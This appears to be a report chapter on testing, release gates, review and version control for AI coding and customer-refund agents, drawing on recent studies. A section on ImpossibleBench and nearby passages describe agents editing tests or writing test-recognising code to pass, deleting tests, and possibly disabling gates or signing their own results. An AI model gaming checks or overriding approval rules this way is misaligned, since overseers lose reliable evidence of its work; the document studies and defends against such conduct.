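*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined repeated runs, reworded instructions and injected faults in one test. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% with versions that included irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs when tools refused calls because of a rate limit and 98.8% when tools timed out, but that gap is about four runs in 80 and could easily be noise. The study used 20 tasks, two older models and two runs per condition, so it is more useful as a test design than as evidence about current agents.

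### A release rule

Before testing, the shop can write down a release rule that combines these measures. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and the shop would set its own based on what each kind of failure costs.

| Condition | Threshold | Result for the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% interval lies above 75% | 82%, interval 73% to 89%: borderline |
| Named harmful actions: refunding the wrong payment, refunding more than the order's value, opening unrelated customer records | None in 300 runs on separate tasks | None: met |
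| Regression | 95% interval rules out a loss of more than 3 points | Loss of 0.8 to gain of 13.7: met |
| Cost | At most $1.25 per completed refund | $1.12: met |

Wang and colleagues recommend dividing the total cost, including failed attempts and human review, by the number of successes. If a run costs $0.20 and each failure takes $4 of staff time, 100 runs of the new version with 18 failures cost $20 plus $72, or $1.12 for each of the 82 successful refunds. The current version costs $1.68 by the same calculation. A model that cost twice as much per run but succeeded 90% of the time would be cheaper than either, at $0.89.

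A result is borderline when its interval includes the threshold. The rule should specify what happens next, because a team that can retest whenever it likes will eventually get a pass by luck. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The shop might extend the test once, by 200 new tasks, and keep the current version if the combined result still does not pass. It should then use slightly wider intervals at both stages, because an unacceptable version would have two chances to pass by luck. With 97.5% intervals, every verdict in the table stays the same. If the success rate remained at 82% over all 300 tasks, the wider interval would start at about 76%, and the new version would pass.

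Zero tolerance should apply only to the named actions, and a person should confirm each violation in the trace. One confirmed harmful action should stop the release, however good the other results are. If the shop instead required every run to pass, and the grader wrongly failed 1% of good runs, a perfect agent would have a 99% chance of being blocked over 500 runs.

Jarmak advises teams to run the current version again alongside the new one instead of relying on its old score. If the current version does worse than before, something in the test environment may have changed, and the release should wait until someone finds the cause. If the team edits the new version, it should restart the test, because the earlier passes were for different software. The team should read the results for each kind of task as well as the average, which can hide a complete failure on one of them.

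She suggests starting with five to ten tasks. That is enough to catch the return of a known fault, but not to measure a moderate regression. Even if one version passes five tasks that the other fails, and the reverse never happens, an exact paired test gives a *p* of 0.06. With six such tasks, *p* is 0.03.

The thresholds also depend on whether someone checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its output, but unacceptable when it works alone. They recommend minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to live use. They don't test whether such thresholds reduce failures after release.

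### Whether test scores predict live results

Many teams rely mainly on evidence from live use. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the teams in the case studies had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They used user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions and compare the results.

Gong and colleagues compared test scores with A/B results for 20 versions of the GitHub Copilot model that suggests code as developers type. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the links between five sets of tests and live behaviour was statistically significant. Each correlation used at most ten versions, so the study could have missed a fairly strong link. One test score rose with both the number of suggestions that users accepted and the number they dismissed, so it may partly have measured how often the model suggested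 anything.

The final model did better than its predecessor on code completion tests. The baseline in live use was different, because there the predecessor worked alongside a separate completion model. When the new model went live without other changes, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the old pair and kept 13% fewer of the characters they had accepted. With changes to the editor software around the new model, dismissals were 10% lower than with the old pair, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Testing the model alone could not have predicted either live result.

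Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, had more success with a conversational assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier to estimate from the assistant's replies whether a user would soon come back. A formula combined the classifier's score with other information, including whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier. They then fixed the formula and compared its predictions with 113 results from eight later A/B experiments.

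| Prediction method | Predicted changes | Correct | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score alone | 72 | 24 | 31 |
| Combined formula | 75 | 58 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from comparisons between models of different tiers, where the classifier alone usually predicted the wrong direction. Comparisons between versions of the same tier are closer to the shop's change of prompt, and in those the formula was correct in 25 of 42 predictions and the classifier alone in 23 of 40. Li and colleagues were also predicting how much people used the assistant, and usage can rise even if the assistant completes fewer tasks.

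*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of up to 0.74 between a language model's scores for an agent's business proposals and the proposals' results in live experiments. This is evidence about the quality of proposals, not how reliably an agent carries out a task. None of these studies compares an agent's success rate on test tasks with its success rate on the same kind of live work, and the published research appears to lack such a comparison. Gupta advises expecting 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but has no live data to support this.

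Test results may not match live performance. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows mathematically that a fixed set of prompts can rank two models differently from an A/B test, because people change what they ask depending on the model they are using. If the refund agent became good at simple cases, for example, customers might bring it more complicated disputes, and its live success rate could fall even though the agent had improved. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argues that rankings based on average scores don't carry over to unfamiliar settings, and proposes choosing configurations by how well their test rankings predict later ones. The paper includes a plan for a pilot study but no results yet.

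The shop can collect its own evidence by recording, for each release, the change its tests predicted and the change in live results. This will take time, because with only ten releases the rank correlation between the two would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. Until the shop has that evidence, a good test score is a reason to try the new version on a small share of refunds, though rare harm will again be hard to detect there.

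## Test coverage in the software that agents change

A coding agent depends on the tests for the software it edits, as well as on the tests that measure the agent itself. When the shop's coding agent repairs the tax code, it can run the shop's tests after each edit and use any failures as feedback to decide what to change next. When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before someone merges it into the main version of the code. The tests also serve as a gate if the shop allows a merge only after they pass.

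Agents need quick feedback, so they may run only the few tests closest to an edit. The gate can take longer and should run the full test suite on a machine the agent doesn't control. Jarmak ties each verdict to a particular version of the code, the checking program and the environment, so a later edit needs a new verdict. The gate should also test the change together with the latest version of the main branch, because two changes that pass separately can fail when combined.

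### Full coverage and a wrong refund

Line coverage is the percentage of a program's lines that run during its tests. Low coverage reveals untested code, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests would notice a wrong result. Suppose the shop calculates refunds for double-charged tax like this:

```python
def refund_due(price, discount, tax_paid, rate):
    correct_tax = price * rate
    return tax_paid - correct_tax
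```

The only test uses a $100 order with no discount and an 8% tax rate. The customer paid $16 in tax, and the test expects a refund of $8. The test passes and runs every line of the function, so coverage is 100%. But the function ignores the discount. If the order had a $20 discount, the correct tax would be $6.40. A customer who was charged twice that, $12.80, should get $6.40 back, but the function returns $4.80.

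Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults. A program introduces one small fault at a time, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Suppose a developer has corrected the second line to `(price - discount) * rate` but left the test unchanged.

| Planted fault | Refund on the $100 test order (expected $8) | Caught |
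|---|---|---|
| `price - discount` becomes `price + discount` | $8 | No |
| `* rate` becomes `/ rate` | −$1,234 | Yes |
| `tax_paid - correct_tax` becomes `tax_paid + correct_tax` | $24 | Yes |

The score is two out of three, and the surviving mutant shows that the shop has no test with a discount. A test that expects $6.40 for the discounted order would catch this mutant, which returns $3.20. It would also have caught the original fault.

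Mutation testing is slow because each mutant needs its own test run, but a team can limit it to the lines an agent has changed. Some mutants don't alter the program's behaviour, so a perfect score may be impossible. Mutants are also simpler than many real faults, so a score of 80% doesn't mean the tests would catch 80% of an agent's mistakes.

Adding more tests does not guarantee a better score. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compares test suites written by three agents with suites written by human developers. The agent that wrote the fewest tests (an average of 47 per project) caught 0.37 mutants per added test, while the agent that wrote the most (299) caught 0.09. Between 8% and 14% of the agents' tests checked nothing useful, compared with 11% of the human developers' tests.

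### Agents with and without test runs

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of feedback by restricting what agents could run. Three coding agents each attempted 200 SWE-bench tasks at five levels of access, for 3,000 runs in total. At the strictest level, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the environment lacked the software the projects needed.

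The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, solved only 1.25 percentage points more tasks with unlimited access than at the strictest level, and the difference was not statistically significant. The third agent, OpenCode with a small open model, solved 10% of tasks either way. Without test runs, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half as long.

The tests themselves may still be useful, because agents at the strictest level could still read them. Running them may also have a modest benefit. If the two conditions disagreed on 10% of the commercial agents' 400 pairs of runs, the 95% interval would extend about 3 points either side of the estimate. The models may also have seen some of these public fixes in training, which would make feedback less useful than in a private codebase.

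The agents' choice of checks helps explain the small effect. Of the commercial agents' failed attempts, 81–100% had passed the agent's own checks. By contrast, agents in the BOBA experiment did better when they learned that a developer's hidden test had failed. Feedback seems to help more when it contains information the agent could not work out alone.

### Writing tests first

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test before writing the code that makes it pass. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) instructed a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, to work this way on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In another condition, they added a text file that lists the tests related to each source file. The agent could look up the files it had changed and run the tests most likely to break.

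| Result | Default prompt | Tests first | Tests first, with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Previously passing tests that broke | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 of 86 | 25 of 75 | 25 of 74 |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that the tests-first instructions increased regressions and that the map reduced them by 70%. But both differences depend on a few patches (sets of code changes) that broke every test in their task. Four such patches account for 683 of the 799 broken tests in the tests-first condition, and two account for 402 of the 562 with the default prompt. Without those six patches, the regression rate would be below 2% in both conditions. In every condition, about a third of patches broke something, so the trial doesn't show that either change makes regressions less frequent.

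Mehta's experiment, described earlier, also found no benefit from making GPT-5 write a failing test first. A map could still save time if a project's full test suite takes hours, provided the gate runs every test later.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used prompts to change how often agents wrote new test files. They instructed two models that wrote few or a moderate number of tests to write more, and two that nearly always wrote tests to stop. Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once with each prompt.

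| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, before and after | Change in points (95% interval) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359, 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371, 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317, 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300, 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) | −33% |

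None of the changes is significant, but the intervals for Kimi and DeepSeek are consistent with a loss of about 6 points from not writing new tests. The two models told to write tests did so on at least 95% of tasks, but Kimi still wrote them on 30% of tasks after being told not to, and DeepSeek on 15%. Some of the original runs used a different version of the harness, so the prompt may not explain every difference.

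Many of these files would have been poor at blocking faulty changes. The tests Claude Opus 4.5 wrote had an average of about 20 statements per task that printed a value and 5 assertions, which fail if a condition is false. Printing a refund amount may help the agent understand the code, but a wrong amount won't stop a merge unless something checks it.

All these experiments measure whether the agent solves its current task. A test that stays in the project could also catch a regression months later, when another agent edits the same code. In BOBA, agents broke earlier work in 23–43% of attempts, so such a test could often be useful.

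### What happened when teams adopted agents

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affect everyone, but it can't separate the effect of the tools from that of other changes a developer made at the same time.

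Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early-2025 level. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use in their main estimate. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, but reverts per developer still rose about 1.4-fold because there were so many more pull requests. Counting reverts also leaves out faults that nobody notices or that someone fixes another way.

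Even if the fault rate stays constant, more faults get past the tests as the number of changes grows. Suppose 10% of changes contain a fault and the tests catch 60% of those. Out of 1,000 changes, 40 faulty ones get through. If agents double the number of changes, 80 faulty ones get through, and the tests would have to catch 80% of faults to bring the number back to 40.

The other large study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), covers open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It compared 806 adopters with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor, again using difference-in-differences. The adopters added far more code at first, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that inspects code without running it rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 42%. Much of this came with larger codebases.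 After adjusting for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9% higher.

Neither study separates well-tested projects from poorly tested ones, so neither can show whether good tests protect a project from agents' mistakes. The company study divides code by age. AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, but the researchers don't report which group had better tests. The Cursor study recommends coverage requirements that grow with the amount of code added, but it didn't measure coverage.

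To find out whether better tests let fewer faults reach users, researchers could measure each team's mutation score before it adopts agents and count those faults afterwards. Teams with good tests probably differ in other ways, such as experience, so a stronger design would improve the tests for randomly chosen parts of the code before the agents start work.

### Agents that change the tests to pass

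*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat to pass tests, using tests altered to contradict the written instructions. The agents were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant cheating. On altered SWE-bench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected result.

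These were 2025 models facing impossible tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports a screen of 504 more typical coding steps by four agents. The agents edited test files in 445 steps, as the tasks required, and removed 101 assertion lines. The screen found no step in which the code passed the agent's version of the tests but failed the original tests. Even if the steps were independent, the true rate could still be about 0.6%.

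ImpossibleBench also tested several remedies:

- Read-only tests prevented edits and preserved the agents' performance on normal tasks, but agents could still write code that targeted the tests.
- Hidden tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on normal tasks, since agents lost useful feedback.
- An option to stop and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

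Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on normal tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. The team can reduce this conflict by letting the agent read and run the ordinary tests while the gate also runs a few that the agent has never seen. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents that built other agents often fitted their work to the visible cases and failed on new ones, which supports keeping some tests hidden.

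Read-only tests cause a problem when the required behaviour changes and an old test becomes wrong. *ExecCritic* (2026) points out that changing a test during a run can correct bad evidence but also changes the standard for success. The gate can therefore run the last approved version of every existing test, along with any new tests from the agent, until a person approves an edit.

*FrogNano* (2026) suggests that the reviewer check whether the correct fix would make the new assertion true. Changing an expected refund from $4.80 to $6.40 passes this check if the tax rules require $6.40. Replacing the amount with an assertion that the refund is a number would let almost any mistake through. The reviewer in *FrogNano* can look up a known correct fix, but the shop would have to rely on the bug report and the tax rules.

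### Tests that give the wrong answer

When one agent writes both the code and its test, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. If the agent thinks that tax applies to the price before the discount, it will write a function that calculates tax that way and a test that expects the same result. Coverage will be complete, and mutation testing may also give a high score, because it measures how well the tests detect changes in the code's present behaviour, even if that behaviour is wrong.

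Mocks, which are simple stand-ins for other components such as the payment service, can hide mistakes in a similar way. If the agent's mock accepts 6.40 as an amount in dollars but the real service expects 640 cents, the tests pass and the live refund is wrong. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of their commits (saved sets of edits) that changed tests, compared with 26% for other authors. The shop can catch such mismatches by running a few tests against the payment company's test service.

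Having someone other than the agent write the test can keep the agent's mistakes in the fix from being repeated in the test. Someone who has not seen the fix can work out the expected refunds from the tax rules, then confirm that the new test fails on the old code. There is little direct evidence for this practice. In *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026), removing a separate reviewing agent from a test-writing system lowered its mutation score from about 84% to 78%. The reviewer also gave the system an extra round of revision, so its independence may not explain the whole difference.

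A test can also go out of date and still pass. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a change to how a program formatted web pages. One test removed line breaks before comparing results, so it could not detect the new format and kept passing. No agent updated it, not even one that repaired every failing test, because the agents were looking for failures. Planting a fault in the new formatting code could have exposed the gap.

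Flaky tests cause the opposite problem, because they sometimes fail when the code is correct. If each of 1,000 tests fails by mistake once in 1,000 runs, about 63% of full runs will contain a false failure. An agent that trusts the result may edit working code. Rerunning the tests until they pass is also risky, because a test that catches a real fault in only half of its runs has an 88% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A team can find flaky tests by running the suite repeatedly on unchanged code. It should keep them out of the gate until someone repairs them, and record which behaviour has no working test in the meantime.

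### When reviewers cannot keep up

Human review could catch a weakened test or a shared mistake, but agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For the reasons given above, the flat revert rate is weak evidence that automated review safely replaced human review.

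Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found an 8-point gap between AI and other pull requests that disappeared after weighting by contributor. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones.

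Reviewers may be skipping the wrong changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that most projects review nearly everything. Among those that merge some work without review, 69% of agents' pull requests for tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A weakened test can let faults through in every later change, even though changing a test looks harmless because it doesn't alter the product.

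If the team can't review everything, it should prioritize deleted tests, loosened assertions and new mocks, which a program can flag. It can also require a named person's approval for any edit to existing tests or to the gate's settings, since an agent that can change those settings could turn the gate off.

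## Version control for code, prompts, models and tools

Version control keeps a change separate from the live code until tests and reviewers have checked it. Without that separation, a bad change would already be live by the time they caught it. If a fault still gets through, version control lets the team find the change that caused it and reverse it. Teams can use it for an agent's prompts, model settings and tool definitions as well as for code.

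### Commits, branches and reverts

In Git, the most widely used version control system, a project and its history form a repository. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project's files with an author, a time, a message and a link to the commit before it. Git names each commit by a hash of all these contents, so altering an old commit changes the name of every later one, as in the hash-chained log described earlier.

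A branch is a named line of commits. The shop's live code comes from the main branch. When the coding agent starts on the tax fault, it creates a new branch from the latest main commit and saves its work there, so customers notice nothing. A developer can then review the diff, a list of the lines the agent added and removed. If the diff looks right, the developer merges the branch, which brings its changes into main.

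If the merged fix breaks gift cards, a developer can revert it by adding a new commit that makes the opposite changes. Other people's later work stays in place, but if later commits have changed the same lines, Git may stop until a person resolves the conflict. The faulty commit also stays in the history, so if an agent commits a password, the shop has to replace the password even after a revert.

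Small commits make faults easier to find. If a test passed 1,000 commits ago and fails today, a developer can test the commit in the middle to learn which half contains the fault, and keep halving. Ten tests are enough to find the commit that introduced it. The developer must then find the fault within that commit, which is much easier if it changed five lines rather than 2,000. The method also needs a reliable test, because if each result is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

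### A routine for agents

A team can combine these operations into a routine for every coding run:

1. The harness notes the current commit on the main branch and creates a new branch from it in a separate working copy, so the agent can't overwrite a developer's unfinished edits.
2. The harness commits the agent's changes after each step that leaves the code in a sensible state.
3. Each commit names the agent's own account, the person who gave the instruction and the run identifier, which leads to the trace.
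4. The server that holds the main branch refuses direct changes to it. It also refuses deletion and forced pushes, which replace existing history.
5. The agent opens a pull request. The gate runs the tests, and someone other than the person who gave the instruction reviews the diff.
6. The server merges only the version that passed. Any further edit cancels the approval.

Rules on the server matter more than rules on the agent's machine, because anyone can skip Git's local pre-commit checks with a single option. The agent's credential should let it write only to its own branches, and it must not let the agent change the rules for the main branch.

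The separate working copy can be an extra working folder attached to the same Git repository, or a full copy of the repository inside a sandbox. Extra folders are quick to create and save space, but they share a single history, so an agent that can run any command in one folder can delete branches that belong to another. A full copy in a sandbox avoids this problem.

The version history needs a copy that the agent can't reach. Gene Kim, who writes about software delivery, reports in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that he has seen AI coding end in deleted tests and even deleted repositories. Version control can restore only what someone has committed, so it can't recover the shop's customer database or a settings file that nobody added to the repository.

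Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions from the repository at the start of each run. An agent that edits this file changes how later agents behave, so a named person should have to approve such edits, as they do for changes to the gate.

### Several agents in one repository

When several agents work at once, each needs its own branch and working copy so that they can't overwrite each other's files. Their changes may still conflict when the team merges them. Suppose each agent edits 5 of a project's 200 files, chosen at random. Two agents have a 12% chance of editing at least one of the same files. Ten agents form 45 pairs, of which about five would overlap. With twenty agents, about 23 pairs would. Real work tends to cluster in a few busy files, which would make overlaps more common. Git can usually combine edits to different parts of a file, so not every overlap needs a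 person to resolve it.

The gate also limits how much agents working in parallel can achieve. If it tests changes one at a time against the latest main branch and takes 20 minutes for each, the team can merge at most 72 changes a day.

A team can reduce conflicts by giving agents tasks in different parts of the code and merging finished work quickly. It can also use locks, which reserve a resource for one run at a time. Locks are useful for resources that agents share even when they have separate working copies of the code. Two agents that share a test database, for example, can make each other's tests fail even if their code never overlaps. A lock should expire after a set time, or a crashed run could hold it forever.

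Hua (2026), in *Beyond the Agent Harness*, assigns this coordination to a layer above the agent harness. That layer schedules runs, holds the locks and passes information from one run to the next. Hua's system does this for six projects with a choice of three agent harnesses. Hua designed, operated and evaluated the system alone, so it is a useful example of the design but weak evidence that other teams would benefit.

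### Recording where a change came from

The provenance of a change is the record of who or what made it and which checks it went through. The author's name in a commit is weak evidence, because Git accepts any name the user enters. If an agent works through a developer's account, its commits look like the developer's. Giving the agent its own account fixes this, provided the server checks the login. Some teams squash a branch when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can drop the agent's name, so the pull request should also keep the run identifier.

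Statistics on agents' contributions also depend on whether work is attributed by pull request or by line. Hua cites Uber's report that agents account for more than 70% of its pull requests, and points out that this is not their share of the code. If agents open seven pull requests of 20 lines each and people open three of 300 lines each, agents account for 70% of the pull requests but only 13% of the lines.

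A gate can also issue a signed receipt that records the commit it tested, the commands it ran and the results. Anyone can later use the signature to check that the receipt came from the holder of a secret key. The agent must not have access to that key, or it could sign its own passing result. SLSA, a set of security standards for building software, similarly requires that user-written build steps have no access to the signing key.

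*Proof-or-Stop*, a system that Hua describes, treats an agent's statements as claims and lets work proceed only with fresh evidence tied to hashes of the code, the policy and the commands. In an offline test, it rejected 18 kinds of tampering. However, it keeps its key on a single machine, and its design doesn't cover an attacker who controls the machine that runs the checks. In Hua's own system, the program that checks the code and the program that publishes it run under the same user account. A weak test can also produce a genuine receipt, because a signature doesn't measure the quality of the tests.

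### What else needs a version

To reproduce a run, a team needs to know everything that could have affected it. Code is only one part.

| Part | What to record | A change that could alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact dated identifier, reasoning effort and other settings | The provider moves a general model name to a newer version |
| Prompt | Full text, including instruction files | Someone shortens the refund policy |
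| Tools | Names, descriptions, argument formats, version of each service | A description no longer mentions an approval rule |
| Agent harness | Version and settings | An update drops old messages sooner |
| Permissions | Access rights, spending limits, approval rules | The refund limit rises from $50 to $500 |
| Environment | Container image and software packages | A stricter sandbox blocks a command |
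| Test tasks | Instructions, starting states, graders | A corrected grader raises the score of an unchanged agent |

The simplest approach is to list all these versions in one file, called a manifest, and keep it in the repository with the code. Changing any part then requires a commit to the manifest, which has to pass the same gate as a code change. The harness writes the manifest's commit identifier into every trace, so anyone reading the trace can look up the full configuration.

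A manifest also records which combinations the team has tested. If each of the seven parts has two versions, there are 128 possible combinations, and the team may have tested only two of them. A rollback should therefore restore a whole manifest. If the shop restored only last month's prompt, it might refer to a tool that no longer exists.

A model's answers vary, so reproducing a run means repeating it often enough to see whether the same failure appears at about the same rate. The team also needs the saved tool results, because a customer's record may have changed since the original run. If the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can run the old configuration, and the stored traces are the only evidence.

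### A change in behaviour without a change in code

Suppose the shop requires staff approval for refunds on orders more than 30 days old. The refund agent has passed such orders to staff for months. One Monday it starts refunding them itself, although nobody has changed the code for two weeks.

The shop compares the configuration in Monday's traces with the previous week's and finds two differences. On Friday, someone in customer support edited the refund tool's description on a settings page, removing a sentence about the 30-day rule because the prompt already contained it. On Saturday, the provider pointed the model's general name to a newer version. The shop then runs one old order 50 times with each combination of old and new description and model. The results in the table are invented.

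| Wrong refunds in 50 runs | Old tool description | New tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 2 |
| New model | 2 | 31 |

Either change would have looked harmless if the shop had added it alone to the old configuration. The old model followed the rule in the prompt, but the new one seems to follow it reliably only if the tool description repeats it. The shop can restore the description the same day, then move it into the repository and ask the provider for a dated model version. Without recorded versions, staff would probably have spent that day searching the code.

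If the provider offers no dated version, the shop can look for unannounced changes by running 20 fixed tasks every day and investigating whenever the agent passes 14 or fewer. If the agent normally passes 90% of the tasks and the runs are independent, a false alarm happens about once in 90 days. If the true success rate fell to 70%, the shop would have a 58% chance of detecting the drop on any given day and a 93% chance of detecting it within three days.

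Hua reports a real case of this kind, in which an automated test gave a different result after the sandbox changed. The records didn't establish where the fault began, and the remedy was a script that checks the environment before each run. Hua also had two language models classify descriptions of 20 incidents by where the fault arose, which control failed to stop it and where someone fixed it. On each question, the models marked between 8 and 13 incidents as undetermined or unrecorded. Both models came from the same family, and they read only the descriptions, so the original logs may have held more detail. Still, it seems easy to write up an incident without the details that would explain it.

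### DORA's 2025 survey

None of this shows that teams with better version control get better results from AI. In June and July 2025, DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, tried to measure whether they do by surveying 4,867 people who work in software. It also interviewed 78 people over the preceding year. Ninety percent of the survey respondents used AI at work.

DORA measured AI adoption by asking how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it when they had a task, and how much they trusted its output. Among people in similar jobs and workplaces, those with higher adoption reported being more effective, spending more time on valuable work, and having better code and better team, product and organisational performance. They reported about the same levels of burnout and friction, DORA's word for obstacles at work.

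They also reported higher throughput and higher instability. Throughput covers how often a team deploys code, how long a change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. Instability covers the share of changes that cause problems and need fixing, and the share of deployments the team made only to repair a fault users had noticed. DORA looked for evidence that higher AI adoption softened the harm instability does to products and people's wellbeing, and found none.

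The positive link with throughput was new in 2025. In 2024, DORA had estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. DORA suggests that people and tools have since adapted. But Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, notes that the programme moved from four measures of software delivery to five, and TechTarget reports that DORA measured outcomes differently in 2025. These changes could explain some of the reversal.

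DORA also tested whether 15 practices and conditions, which it calls capabilities, changed the link between AI adoption and the outcomes, and found that seven did.

| Capability | Where AI adoption had a better association | Where it had a worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Clear policy on AI | Individual effectiveness, organisational performance, friction, and less certainly throughput | |
| Good internal data | Organisational performance | |
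| AI tools with access to internal data | Individual effectiveness, code quality | |
| Strong version control | Individual effectiveness (frequent commits), team performance (frequent rollbacks) | |
| Small batches of work | Product performance, friction | Individual effectiveness |
| Focus on users | Team performance | |
| Good internal software platform | Organisational performance | Friction |

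DORA found that AI adoption was associated with a medium increase in individual effectiveness even among people who committed changes to version control very rarely, and a large increase among those who did so very often. AI adoption was also associated with a medium increase in team performance among people who used rollbacks very often, but DORA found no clear link among those who used them very rarely.

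The table does not include instability. In DORA's diagram of the results, none of the seven capabilities changes the link between AI adoption and instability, and DORA says that relying on rollbacks does not directly reduce instability. Harvey and Park (2025), in *From adoption to impact*, call frequent commits and good rollback "essential for maintaining stability in an AI-assisted world", which may be true but is not something the survey found.

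### How much the survey supports

Each respondent answered only once, so the survey can't show what came first. Well-run teams may both commit more often and find better uses for AI. DORA adjusts for differences such as role, company size and the age of the software, but it can't adjust for what it didn't measure, and it describes its results as comparisons, not effects. The rollback result is especially hard to interpret, since a team might roll back often because it is good at undoing mistakes or because it makes many of them.

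The answers are also opinions. Each respondent rated both their trust in AI and their own effectiveness, so a generally optimistic person would score high on both. DORA cites a METR study in which developers who were 19% slower with AI tools believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

Opinions about AI can also shift quickly. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said that AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Atlassian cautioned that its findings reflect perceptions, not measurements from company systems, according to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*. The study of 802 developers described in the previous section instead counted pull requests, and the share of them that reverted earlier work fell slightly.

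DORA's estimates of AI's links with the ten outcomes are small. They are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary between people, and the scale on DORA's chart ends at 0.20. At 0.20, someone whose AI adoption was one standard deviation above average would typically be at the 58th percentile for the outcome instead of the 50th. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the numbers showed an improvement but "not a huge improvement".

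DORA gives these estimates with 89% credible intervals, which means that, given its model and data, each interval has an 89% chance of containing the true value. It chose 89% partly to show that any such threshold is arbitrary. The more common 95% interval would be about 23% wider, so it would include zero for a result whose 89% interval only just excludes it.

Chance is a bigger concern for the capabilities. If DORA tested all 15 capabilities against all ten outcomes and there were no real interactions, about 16 of the 150 intervals would exclude zero by chance. DORA reports 15 interactions. It guards against chance findings by assuming at the start that every interaction is probably small. But if a quarter of the respondents answered the questions on capabilities, that assumption would shrink a typical estimate by only about 1%. DORA also checks whether a result improves predictions and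 fits its theory, and it may have tested fewer combinations, so chance probably doesn't explain all the interactions. Its methodology chapter doesn't give the figures needed to check this.

That chapter and the one on capabilities also don't name the eight candidates that failed to qualify, so readers can't tell whether testing or observability was among them. Both could still be important if they were, because DORA was looking for practices that increase the benefit of AI. Good tests would not qualify if they improved every team's results by the same amount, with or without AI.

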